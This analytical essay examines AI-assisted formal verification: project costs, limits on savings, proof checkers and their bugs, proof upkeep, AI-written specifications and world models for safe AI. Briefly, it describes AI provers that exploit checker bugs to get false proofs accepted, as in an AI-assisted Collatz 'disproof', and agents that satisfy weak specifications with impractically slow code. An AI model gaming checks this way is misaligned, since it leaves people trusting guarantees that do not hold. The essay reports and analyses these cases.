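| curve25519-dalek (August) | Rust code computes the right results | 2,031 checks in Verus | 11.4 hours, $467 | Wrote the public requirements and trusted facts, chose the order of work |
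| ChaCha20 (August) | Portable Rust code follows the standard | 13 checks in Verus | 15 minutes, $4.14 | Wrote a formal version of the standard |
| Cryptographic standards in Rust (September) | Rust code for SHA-3, ML-KEM and others | 125,000 lines of Lean | A few dollars per line of Rust | Wrote prompts, instructions and Lean automation |
| 123 open-source libraries (October) | 239 RISC-V programs don't crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million lines of Rocq | Unclear | Wrote the original fuzz tests |
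| Signal's libsignal (November) | Security of two parts of the protocol, down to the AArch64 program | 6.5 million lines of Lean | Four weeks, cost undisclosed | Set the goals, reviewed every specification and 1% of the code |

Nearly all these figures come from the teams that did the work. Anthropic reported the numbers for the 123 libraries and DeepMind those for libsignal, and the press has mostly repeated them. The four-hour figure for DIII-D comes from a user of Harmonic's product. Sun and colleagues are academics, but two of them also work for &Truth, a start-up that has raised $70 million to automate verification.

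Anyone with enough computing power can confirm that the proofs are valid, because DeepMind is publishing its specifications and proofs, and Sun and colleagues have released their system and instructions for repeating the run. Outsiders cannot confirm how many people worked on a project or for how long. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, called DeepMind's work "a major breakthrough", but he was commenting on a favourable result about his own product.

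## Where does the cost go once finding proofs is cheap?

The large projects of 2026 cut the price of proof roughly a hundredfold, but people still decided what to prove, read the specifications and chose what to take on trust. Even if proof search were free, somebody would have to pay for the rest of a guarantee, which has seven parts in all:

| Part | Example | Can software reject a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
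| Specification | "The result is one of the two numbers" | Rarely |
| Model of the environment | Whole numbers wrap round at 32 bits | Sometimes, by testing the model against a real machine |
| Invariants and structure | The counter equals a + b whenever the lock is free | Yes, because the proof fails |
| Proof search | The steps that establish the invariant | Yes, the kernel does |
| Running the checker | Replaying the finished proof | Yes, a second checker can |
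| Human audit | Reading the specification and the assumptions | No |
| Upkeep | Repairing proofs after the code or the tools change | Yes, while the specification stays the same |

The last column helps to explain why AI has done so well at proof search, where the kernel rejects a model's invalid proofs. No comparable program checks whether a specification states the right requirements.

### The ceiling on savings

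Suppose a guarantee costs 100 units, and AI does the work behind 90 of them at a thousandth of the cost. Those 90 units shrink to 0.09, but the other 10 stay the same. The total falls to 10.09, so the guarantee is only about 9.9 times cheaper.

In general, if AI takes over a share p of the cost and makes that share k times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − p). The same formula, known as Amdahl's law, gives the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. With p = 0.9, a tenfold cut in the price of the automated work makes the guarantee 5.3 times cheaper, a hundredfold cut 9.2 times and a thousandfold cut 9.9 times. After the thousandfold cut, proof search is less than 1% of the remaining bill, so a better prover saves almost nothing.

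The size of k is uncertain. Cook estimates 132,800 hours of human work for the Navier–Stokes formalization, against 17 hours for the machine, which suggests a k of about 7,800. But a reader who commented on Cook's post put the computing at $1 million to $2 million, which would pay for about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time and make k about 13. The reader gives no source, and Cook's figure assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalize as a page of a textbook. With p = 0.9, though, the total cost falls by a factor of 5.9 if the reader is right and 10 if Cook is, so mistakes about k matter much less than mistakes about p.

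In the first section's example, a guarantee that cost £2 million was worth £750,000. If AI can do the work behind 90% of that cost 1,000 times more cheaply, the price falls to about £202,000, well below the guarantee's value. If AI can do only the work behind half the cost, the price can't fall below £1 million, however good the prover gets. For the price to reach £750,000, AI has to take over work that makes up at least 62.5% of the cost.

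### The same sum for seL4

seL4 is the one large project with published person-years for each kind of work, and it gives very different answers depending on which costs one includes. The table assumes that AI does its part 1,000 times more cheaply.

| Costs included | Person-years | Work AI takes over | Total falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 22.7 | The two refinement proofs (11) | 1.9 |
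| Everything except tools and libraries | 13.7 | The two refinement proofs (11) | 5.1 |
| Specifications and proofs only | 11.5 | The two refinement proofs (11) | 22.5 |
| Specifications and proofs only | 11.5 | The proofs, apart from the work on invariants (4.6) | 1.7 |
| Everything | 22.7 | Everything except the two specifications (22.2) | 43.5 |

A team that starts from scratch, as seL4's did, has to build the tools and a formal model of the C language, so free proofs would only halve its costs. A team that inherits the tools would save a larger share, but the factor of 22.5 applies only if someone else also pays for the code.

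The fourth row is the worst case for invariants, in which people have to do all the work on them and AI makes very little difference. The seL4 team spent 6.4 person-years on invariants, and nobody knows how much of that went into thinking of them and how much into proving them. Agents planned much of the curve25519-dalek proof themselves, so the true figure is probably well above 1.7 for that kind of code, but Vero's unfinished repositories are a reason not to assume the same for all code.

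The last row is too generous because its half a person-year for the specifications excludes the hundreds of corrections the team made to them during the proofs. If the specifications took 1.5 person-years, the factor drops from 43.5 to about 15. All five rows also exclude later maintenance.

### Checking millions of lines

Checking a proof takes very little computation compared with finding it. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of 36 programs that check Lean proofs, showed that Lean's official checker needs about 34 minutes of processor time and 9.9 GB of memory to check Mathlib, which takes up 5.9 GB in the format the checkers read. The fastest checker needs 63 seconds and half the memory. Another test file, named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations and apparently taken from OpenAI's proof, takes the official checker 11 minutes.

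De Moura puts Mathlib at more than 2.2 million lines, so the official checker handles about 65,000 lines a minute. At that speed, the 180 million lines that Claude wrote about open-source libraries would take about 46 hours to check on one processor and fill almost 500 GB. This is only a rough guide because those proofs are in Rocq, not Lean, but it suggests that checking proofs that may have cost millions of dollars to write would cost a few dollars. Before the check, the proof assistant also has to turn the source files into proof terms, which usually takes longer than the check.

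A short proof can still take a long time to check, because a single step can require the kernel to do a long calculation. One of the arena's tests is only 111 KB, yet the official checker takes 14 seconds on it, about 370 times as long per byte as on Mathlib. A rival checker is more than 11,000 times faster on the same file. Slow cases like this one are therefore often a problem with the checker, which its developers can fix once for everyone.

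By contrast, SPARK, a language for safety-critical software, and Verus usually store no complete proof. The programmer or an agent writes hints into the code, and an automatic prover searches for the proof again at every check, so some of the cost of proof search recurs.

### Can people trust the checker?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the separate checker that Anthropic and Sutherland later ran on their famous theorems. But the disproof relied on bugs in both programs, so the conjecture was still open.

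In a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura explains that the mistake was in Lean's kernel and not in the logic it implements. The kernel skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of definition. The software people normally use to write Lean makes that check itself, so the false proof could get through only if someone sent the definition straight to the kernel.

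On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which anything follows, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and new versions of Lean came out the same day.

nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel had skipped. The old copy had a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which nanoda's maintainers had fixed a week before. The disproof therefore needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and it happened to find both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suspects that it has more to do with the arrival of models strong enough to find such bugs.

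Other evidence fits his explanation. Only days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another bug in the kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026, release notes). That bug couldn't get a false proof past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, made twelve changes to strengthen the kernel. Five of them fixed bugs that could make it accept a false theorem, including the two from July, and two of the five could have let a false proof past comparator when it ran without an outside checker. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, points out in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs.

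A second checker still helps a great deal. If two checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a given false proof, and their errors were independent, both would accept it once in a million times. The July case shows two ways in which the errors may not be independent:

- The checkers may share a design. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because it had copied the kernel's treatment of those definitions.
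- The prover may look for false proofs that get past every checker. An agent that only has to get a proof accepted has a reason to exploit bugs, and cheap proof search is also cheap bug search.

So de Moura advises using an independent checker and keeping it up to date. In the release notes for the July fix, Lean's developers also promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing, and the arena is part of that effort. According to a Lean (2026) presentation, disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone. The arena includes 97 invalid proofs that every checker should reject. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one of them, but the official checker and nanoda reject them all.

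None of this adds much to the cost of a guarantee, since running an extra checker takes minutes. The larger risk is a false assumption or a wrong requirement. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook considers it far more likely that someone is proving the wrong thing than that the prover has made an error. Cook recalls verified collision-avoidance software for drones that was guaranteed to work only if both objects flew at exactly constant speed and the same altitude.

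To find that kind of mistake, a person still has to read the specification and the assumptions, which come to about 26,000 lines for the proof about Signal's code. If a careful expert reads 100 lines an hour, which is only a guess, the reading takes 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, and costs about $18,000 at the salary implied by seL4's budget. The rough estimate for writing the 6.5 million lines of proof was $150,000, so if proofs become ten times cheaper, the reading will cost more than the proofs.

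### Keeping old proofs working

A proof can stop working even when nobody changes the code. Ochem (2026), the chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops tools for SPARK, gives an example in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. Seven years earlier he had proved that some code for moving data safely around a computer's memory was correct. The code was still correct, but newer versions of the prover search differently and could no longer complete the proof. He knew he would have to find the failing steps, give the prover more time, and add hints where it still got stuck. He expected this to take several days, and he had put it off for years.

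In 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent, with a few general hints. The agent finished in about an hour, and the prover spent most of that time rerunning the proof. He then asked the agent to make the proof easier to check, and it cut the time limit for each step from 600 seconds to 120.

The conditions were nearly ideal, since neither the code nor the specification had changed, and the code already contained Ochem's explanations of why it was correct. AdaCore also benefits if verified software looks easy to maintain. But AI is well suited to repairs like this, because the prover identifies exactly which steps fail and rejects bad repairs.

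Proofs in Lean need similar repairs. Version 4.33.0 compares types more strictly, and the developers warn that automatic proof steps may stop applying lemmas they applied before. When Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem moved to a newer Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. At that rate, five upgrades would take about as many repairs as the project has files. A team that never upgrades avoids this work but keeps every bug in the old kernel. Its safest option is to export the finished proof and check it with an up-to-date independent checker.

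Maintaining a proof can cost more than producing it. If upkeep each year costs 10% as much as the original proof, verifying a system over 20 years of service costs three times as much as the original proof alone. AI that made only the original proof cheaper would then cut the total by a factor of 1.5 at most, because the other two thirds is upkeep.

Updating proofs takes more work for a new feature than for a new tool. Adding single-use permissions to seL4 took a person-year of re-verification because the change broke old invariants. An agent would have to find new invariants, and a person would have to decide whether the specification should change too. Ochem's hour is a poor guide to how much work that would take.

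### Joining proofs from different tools

A complete system usually contains parts that different teams verified with different tools. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, by the formal methods company Galois, calls the resulting problem "Formal Babel" and reports that the field has dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of such things as the C language, computer memory and concurrency. Galois has an interest in the problem, since connecting these descriptions is the kind of work it does, but the problem is real.

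For example, suppose one team proves that a function adds two numbers correctly as long as both are below some limit m. A second team, working in another tool, proves that an encryption program is secure if its addition function is correct for every number below 2m. Both proofs are valid, but together they don't show that the program is secure, because it might pass the function a number between m and 2m. If both proofs were in one proof assistant, its kernel would reject any proof that combined them without closing this gap, but with two tools a person has to notice it. The teams may also use different descriptions of the programming language. In one description of C, a sum that is too large may wrap round, while in another it may be an error that no correct program makes.

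There are three ways to close such gaps:

- People can compare the two statements and trust that they match. This is cheap, but it adds to the audit.
- Someone can prove one of the results again in the other tool. Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, lists a project that does this for s2n-bignum, a library of arithmetic for cryptography whose existing proofs are in HOL Light, another proof assistant.
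- The tools can share a common foundation. Ten tools need 45 separate bridges if every pair is to connect, but only ten if each connects to the same base.

Galois wants the third option, with one extensible formal description of each major language, verified compilers, and verification tools that build on the same definitions. Cheap proof search now makes the second option more attractive, because an agent can redo a proof overnight, but the new statement still has to mean the same as the old one.

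Some teams already build on common tools. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate production Rust cryptography code into Lean, link it to existing Lean libraries of specifications, and have AI provers fill in the proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same approach, with one of the same translation tools, for new code in the cryptographic library that Windows and Azure use. Lean's kernel checks the proofs but not the translation, so if the translation is wrong, the proof is about a different program.

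### Does the bottleneck disappear or only move?

Another reader of Cook's post argues that the bottleneck "moves rather than disappears", and that the expensive human work is in writing down the right requirement. Galois takes a similar view but emphasizes connecting proofs, writing that "AI makes proof abundant; formal methods must make trust abundant."

The reply is that AI will take over the other parts too. The most direct evidence comes from *lf-lean*, by Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries. It describes 1,276 verified translations from Rocq into Lean, which Theorem estimates would have taken about 2.75 person-years. One of the company's tools generated a correctness specification for every translation, so nobody had to decide case by case what "correct" meant. Theorem concludes that verified software can scale without extra human oversight for each new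 piece.

That conclusion is too broad, because the specification for a translation only has to require that it match the original. The same method would work for a fast program that replaces a slow one, or for new code that replaces an old system. It doesn't help with a new product, which has no original.

The savings formula also makes the parts look more separate than they are. The seL4 team found many errors in its specifications only when the proofs failed. When a proof takes hours instead of years, whoever wrote the specification can learn about such an error the same day. The reader who wrote about the moving bottleneck also makes this point and expects cheap proofs to narrow the specification gap in practice. But cheap proofs tend to be long, and long proofs cost more to store, repair and move to new versions of the tools.

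Outside proof search, maintaining and combining proofs look easiest to automate, at least while the specifications stay fixed, because a machine can reject a bad repair. If AI cuts a share p = 0.9 of the cost by a factor of k = 1,000, the total falls by a factor of 9.9. Raising p to 0.99 would increase that factor to 91, but AI would have to automate nine-tenths of the remaining work, much of which is writing specifications, modelling the environment and checking that both are right.

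## Can AI write the specifications too?

Even for a task as simple as sorting a list, the requirement is easy to get wrong. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* uses sorting to illustrate a stronger kind of testing, in which a tool runs the function on thousands of random lists and checks every result against a general rule, in this case that no item may be larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. A proof would not catch the error either, because an empty list is in order, so a kernel would rightly accept a proof that the function meets the requirement.

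The obvious repair is to add that the output contains the same items as the input. But if this only means that every item in one list also appears in the other, a function could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. In a list of payments, one payment would have disappeared. So the specification has to count. If a is the input and r the output, it needs two clauses:

- r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever position i comes before position j
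- every value occurs in r exactly as many times as in a

For a list of whole numbers, only one output satisfies both clauses, but the clauses don't restrict how the program produces it. A program could try every possible ordering until it found a sorted one, which could take 1.3 trillion attempts for 15 items. It could use far more memory than it needs or delete a file along the way. If the items are payments sorted by amount, the clauses also don't determine which of two £50 payments comes first.

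### Why no kernel can check the specification

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the user wants, because the user's wishes aren't written formally. Someone could formalize those wishes a second time and use a proof assistant to check that the two versions are equivalent. That would catch some slips, but both versions might contain the same misunderstanding. A person still has to read a statement, or some consequence of it, and decide whether it matches what they had in mind.

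In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears more than once. A language model typically writes code for the first reading, so a user who meant the second gets a program that runs and looks right but does the wrong thing.

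Intent formalization is Lahiri's name for automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. He distinguishes it from autoformalization, which tries to translate a complete text faithfully. A request like "remove duplicates" is incomplete, so a faithful translation would be just as ambiguous. He suggests first specifying the points most likely to be misread, and specifying more only where the software needs it. A test, such as the single example above, takes the least effort to write. Assertions that the program checks as it runs take more, and logical requirements that a tool proves for all inputs take more still. The most demanding specifications are written in specialised languages and are complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from them.

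Lahiri also proposes judging a specification by its soundness, meaning whether it accepts correct behaviour, and its completeness, meaning whether it rejects incorrect behaviour. Both can be estimated from tests before the program is written. To estimate completeness, one changes the tests' correct outputs into wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects.

Suppose the input is [3, 1, 2]. The correct output is [1, 2, 3], and the four wrong outputs tested are [ ], [1, 2], [1, 2, 2] and [2, 1, 3]. The rule about order rejects only [2, 1, 3], so it scores 25%. With the clause that counts how often each item appears, the specification rejects all four. Both versions accept [1, 2, 3], so checking only for soundness would not have revealed the difference.

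Expert reviewers missed the same flaw in a real specification, which GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every item in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and the reviewers labelled it "strong". Automated testing showed that an empty list always satisfies it. The repair requires an item to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. In the same evaluation, the automated measures found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the labellers had missed.

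A high completeness score can mislead because it depends on which wrong outputs the test includes. Without [1, 2, 2] and [2, 1, 3] in the sorting example, a specification that only required the output to be as long as the input would have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the wrong outputs to imitate mistakes that people and AI models make, which is harder than altering outputs at random.

### How good are AI-written specifications?

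Two benchmarks from May 2025 tested this. VERINA has 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores the code, the specification and the proof separately. When it came out, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a valid proof for 3.6%, with one attempt at each. CLEVER is stricter. The model must write a specification that is provably equivalent to a hidden one written by people, then write a program and prove it correct. The best method completed one of the 161 problems.

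These scores are out of date, as proving has improved enormously since then. Progress in writing specifications is much harder to measure, because Vero and the other large software benchmarks of 2026 supply the specifications and score only the proofs. In 2025, writing the specification was by far the easier task for models. That may no longer be true, because models can practise proving with a kernel that checks their proofs, and no comparable check exists for specifications.

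AI-written specifications can be useful without being complete. Lahiri cites an experiment on real bugs in large Java projects, where language models wrote conditions that a function's output should satisfy. The conditions caught one bug in eight, including some that Daikon, an established tool for inferring such conditions, missed.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a more ambitious system from GitHub's research group. Its agents study an existing codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human work. On three codebases they proved more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because agents that choose what to prove may choose easy theorems. A real bug is worth finding even if the specification that exposed it is poor.

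Results also depend on the user's expertise. The newsletter *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* looks at TLA+, a formal language for specifying how systems behave. Its writer, a TLA+ expert, had argued a year earlier that AI greatly increases what a specifier can do. By the time of the newsletter, 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude", and the writer described what beginners produce with AI as "not good". A beginner may not recognise a bad draft that an expert could throw out.

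### Errors that survived human review

The Vero benchmark shows how many mistakes remain after careful people have checked AI-drafted specifications. AI agents translated the specifications from other formal languages or drafted them from the documentation and tests of Python libraries, and a human curator approved each stage. Each repository took several hours to a few days of a person's time and about $60 of model use. At the salary implied by seL4's budget, two days of work would cost about $1,100, so most of the cost was labour.

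Ye and colleagues then let agents challenge a specification instead of proving that a program met it. An agent could submit a machine-checked proof that the reference program violated the specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that it contradicted another specification. This audit found 38 faulty specifications. They were only 1.4% of the total, but they affected nine of the 43 repositories, and a single impossible requirement makes a repository impossible to finish.

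| Fault | Specifications | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated definition or meaning | 18 | 3 |
| Missing condition | 17 | 6 |
| Mismatch with the reference program | 2 | 1 |
| Direct conflict with another specification | 1 | 1 |

Some of the 38 faults had the same cause. Sixteen of the mistranslations were in one repository, on a data compression method.

The direct conflict was between two specifications for a function that reads Base64, a common way of writing data as text. One required the function to recognise the equals sign as padding, which Base64 uses at the end of the data. The other required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, a range that includes the equals sign, so no program could satisfy both. Each specification looks reasonable by itself, which is probably why a reviewer checking them one at a time missed the conflict.

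Seven of the missing conditions were in a repository about bitmasks, which are rows of ones and zeros. Three specifications required that combining two masks leave the length of the first unchanged, which is false if the second mask is shorter. The other four compared the number of ones with a limit in 64-bit arithmetic and failed for masks too long for the count to fit. The first repair of these four, which counted in ordinary whole numbers, was also wrong. A second AI auditor rejected it, and the final version requires the count to fit. Ye and colleagues then proved that the reference program meets all seven repaired specifications.

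Two agents did the auditing. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 30, with 25 found by both. If the two had searched independently, this overlap would imply a total of about 40 such faults (33 × 30 / 25), leaving one or two undiscovered. But some faults are easier to find than others, which makes the overlap larger, so the true total is probably higher.

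The audit is also limited because it can only catch specifications that demand too much. Every correct sorting program satisfies "the output is in order", so no agent could refute that specification. Agents also couldn't refute the specifications that let Vero's agents replace an efficient algorithm with an impractically slow one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't show that a specification is complete or has the intended meaning.

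### Where else can a specification come from?

The safest basis for a specification is usually something people already trust. If a program works, the specification can require a new version to behave identically, as in Theorem's translations from Rocq to Lean. This takes very little judgement, but the new version keeps every bug in the original.

A published standard is independent of any program, so it can expose bugs that a comparison with old code would miss. But someone has to translate it into a formal specification, and standards can be very long. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* describes a company that started from a 1,500-page specification. A proof of the code also needs a description of the processor, which the standard doesn't provide.

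A dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library from the verification company Cryspen, shows how that description can go wrong. Part of the library implements ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports two places where the code departs from the standard. It also reports an error in the specification of some processor instructions, which undermines the proofs that took that specification as an axiom. This account comes from the firm that found the faults, and Cryspen may see their importance differently.

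Existing tests are another source, as in the crash proofs for 123 libraries, but the specification then covers only what the tests already checked.

Without a standard or tests to work from, an AI model can write a specification by describing what the code does, but the specification will then include the code's bugs. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports an example from the C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters. The list omits "n", so the function wrongly rejects the keyword "nullptr". When Claude Code wrote a specification from this function alone, it included the 16 characters as a requirement, so the buggy code met the specification.

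Ding and colleagues instead derive the specification from what the functions that call this one need it to do. The resulting specification requires the function to recognise all the reserved words of the C standards, so the bug shows up as a violation. Their system examined each of several AI-written programs of up to 143,000 lines in under two days, and found 522 new bugs that the developers' own tests had missed.

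The system doesn't produce proofs, though. Its specifications are in ordinary language, and a language model judges whether the code meets them, then writes a test to confirm each suspected bug, so finding no bugs doesn't guarantee that there are none. The method also fails if the calling functions were written with the same misunderstanding as the code they call, which seems likely when one AI model wrote the whole program.

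### Asking the user

Only the person who wants the program can settle what they meant, but most people can't read a formal specification. The most promising solution is to show them what the specification implies in particular cases.

A system called TiCoder does this while it writes code. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which answer is right. Suppose the user wants a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder might ask whether the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards every program that keeps repeated items. In a controlled study that Lahiri reports, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder.

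The study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also reveals only those ambiguities on which its candidate programs differ. If every candidate implements "remove duplicates" the same way, the user never sees a question about what it means.

Larger systems need tools that choose which consequences to show. Ammann's programme is funding research into tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives some reason to think such tools would help. The company used Claude to verify the mathematics in a paper about its own design, VEIL. The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper and exposed a real bug. But a mistake in the trusted base had made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. Claude had proved the stronger version anyway, though a reviewer can't count on that.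 Succinct found most of the problems only after it built a tool to make reviewing easier, and it recommends building one early.

### Does an AI-written specification give false security?

Kleppmann is optimistic because specifications are much quicker to write than handwritten proofs, and the effort spent on seL4 supports this. A complete specification of sorting, for example, takes only two lines. But he agrees that reading and writing specifications still takes expertise and careful thought.

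June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, are more worried. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers who let AI write specifications may get a false sense of security. Their company depends on human verification expertise, so they have a stake in the answer, but there is a good argument for their view.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a verified function that removes duplicates, and the agent assumes this means keeping one copy of each number. It writes the code, specification and proof accordingly. The kernel accepts the proof, but the program doesn't do what the user wanted. The user might have noticed by trying a few examples, but the proof gives them a reason not to. The proof can't catch this kind of error because the code and the specification come from the same misreading.

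Kleppmann writes mainly about cost, while Andronick and Klein write about trust, so both can be right. Their disagreement matters most for specifications that nobody reviews. The evidence so far favours letting AI draft specifications and search for faults in them, with a person approving the result. Reviewers of Vero's specifications missed faults that AI auditors found, and the auditors could not detect a specification that required too little. It also helps if someone other than the code's author writes the specification, because one misreading is then less likely to affect both.

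### From memory safety to "does no harm"

How much of a specification AI can write depends heavily on the kind of requirement. Memory safety is among the easiest. It requires each read or write to stay inside memory that the program may use at that moment. This definition covers every program in a language, so nobody has to ask the user what they want. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of Rust, whose compiler enforces rules that researchers have formally proved to guarantee memory safety, although the compiler itself is unverified. However, a memory-safe program can still give wrong answers.

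Equivalence, the kind of requirement CompCert meets, is almost as easy to state if there is something to compare with. Someone still has to decide which behaviour counts, for instance whether two programs are equivalent if they return the same results but one leaks a secret key through its timing.

Secrecy needs a description of the attacker as well as the program. A standard definition works like a game. The attacker picks two messages, receives the encrypted form of one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and guesses which it was. The encryption keeps messages secret if every attacker with realistic computing power has

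P(correct guess) ≤ 1/2 + ε

for some tiny ε. The definition is precise, but it covers only an attacker who sees what the game allows. That is why the plan for verifying Signal in the slides of Tegmark (2026) starts with models of the attacker and a list of security properties.

Small differences in wording matter here too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* summarises Signal's guarantee as meaning that a stolen session key exposes neither past nor future messages. That depends on which key is stolen, because some keys expose later messages until the phones mix in a fresh secret. A reviewer who relied on this summary could approve a specification that promised too much or too little.

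Ordinary products are harder to specify than cryptography. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) points out that it's much less clear what "correct" means for something like a social media service than for a theorem. Parts of such a service have clear requirements, such as never showing a private post to a stranger, but nobody has a formal definition of a good news feed. The journalist Cade Metz adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

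"Does no harm" is the hardest requirement on the list and the one that guaranteed safe AI most needs. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

This leaves several decisions to people. They have to list the harms, and any harm missing from the list is allowed. They have to choose ε, and how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks and combine their preferences is an open problem in Ammann's programme. They also have to define "does nothing". For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, doing nothing could mean leaving the present operators in charge or leaving the grid with no control. With no control, blackouts would be so common that almost any controller would pass the test. Once people agree on all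 this, someone still has to calculate the two probabilities, which requires a world model.

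## Can AI build models of the world that a guarantee can rest on?

The specification of a sorting function only has to relate its output to its input, because the function's task ends when it returns a list. Harm from an AI system usually happens after the system produces its output, and somewhere else. If the system orders a power station to generate less power, whether a blackout follows depends on the lines, the weather, the other power stations and the customers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which gave the proposal its name, makes the same distinction. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs, but a requirement about harm concerns how outcomes relate to inputs.

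The world model can be incomplete as long as it predicts what would happen after a given action in enough detail to express the requirement. For example, a model for predicting blackouts has to include each power line's capacity but can leave out who owns it.

Proofs about code also need a model, but a much smaller one. The crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries rely on a description of a RISC-V processor and a simplified version of Linux. People designed both and wrote down how they should behave, and anyone can compare the description with a real machine. At a million comparisons a second, three billion would take 50 minutes.

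Even these models leave things out. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells over and over until bits flip in neighbouring cells that it never touched. A proof can't rule this out if its model assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Models of the power grid leave out much more, because the grid depends on the weather and on customers' behaviour, which nobody designed.

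### How an error in the model gets into the guarantee

Suppose the verifier proves that harm has probability at most d in the model. To find out what this means for the real world, one needs a measure of how far the model is from reality. Let Q(A) be the probability that the model gives to an event A, and P(A) the real probability. The total variation distance, e, is the largest gap between the two for any event:

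e = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

Harm is one of these events, so its real probability can't exceed the model's figure by more than e:

P(harm) ≤ Q(harm) + e ≤ d + e

A better proof can lower d, but it has no effect on e.

For a system that keeps acting, e grows with time. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's prediction of the next step is within ε of reality. Now imagine the model and the world running side by side, matched as closely as possible. They agree on the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, on the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and on all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Therefore

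e ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar rule in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. The table applies this rule to a guarantee over 1,000 steps.

| Harm in the model (d) | Error per step (ε) | Bound on real harm |
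|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.0002% |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate cuts the bound almost a hundredfold, but even a proof a thousand times stronger has no noticeable effect on it.

If the system that balances the grid makes a decision every five minutes, it takes 1,000 steps in three and a half days and about 105,000 in a year. With an error of one in 10,000 per step, the bound over a year rises above 99.99%, which is no guarantee. To keep the yearly risk of a blackout below one in 10,000, as in the first section's example, the error per step would have to be below about one in a billion.

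Observation alone can't establish that. If a model's predictions have been right N times in a row, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that they fail less often than 3/N. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 observations, or about 104 days of five-minute steps, and those days might not include a heatwave. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes three billion observations. That many comparisons took 50 minutes for a processor, but would take about 28,500 years at five-minute steps.

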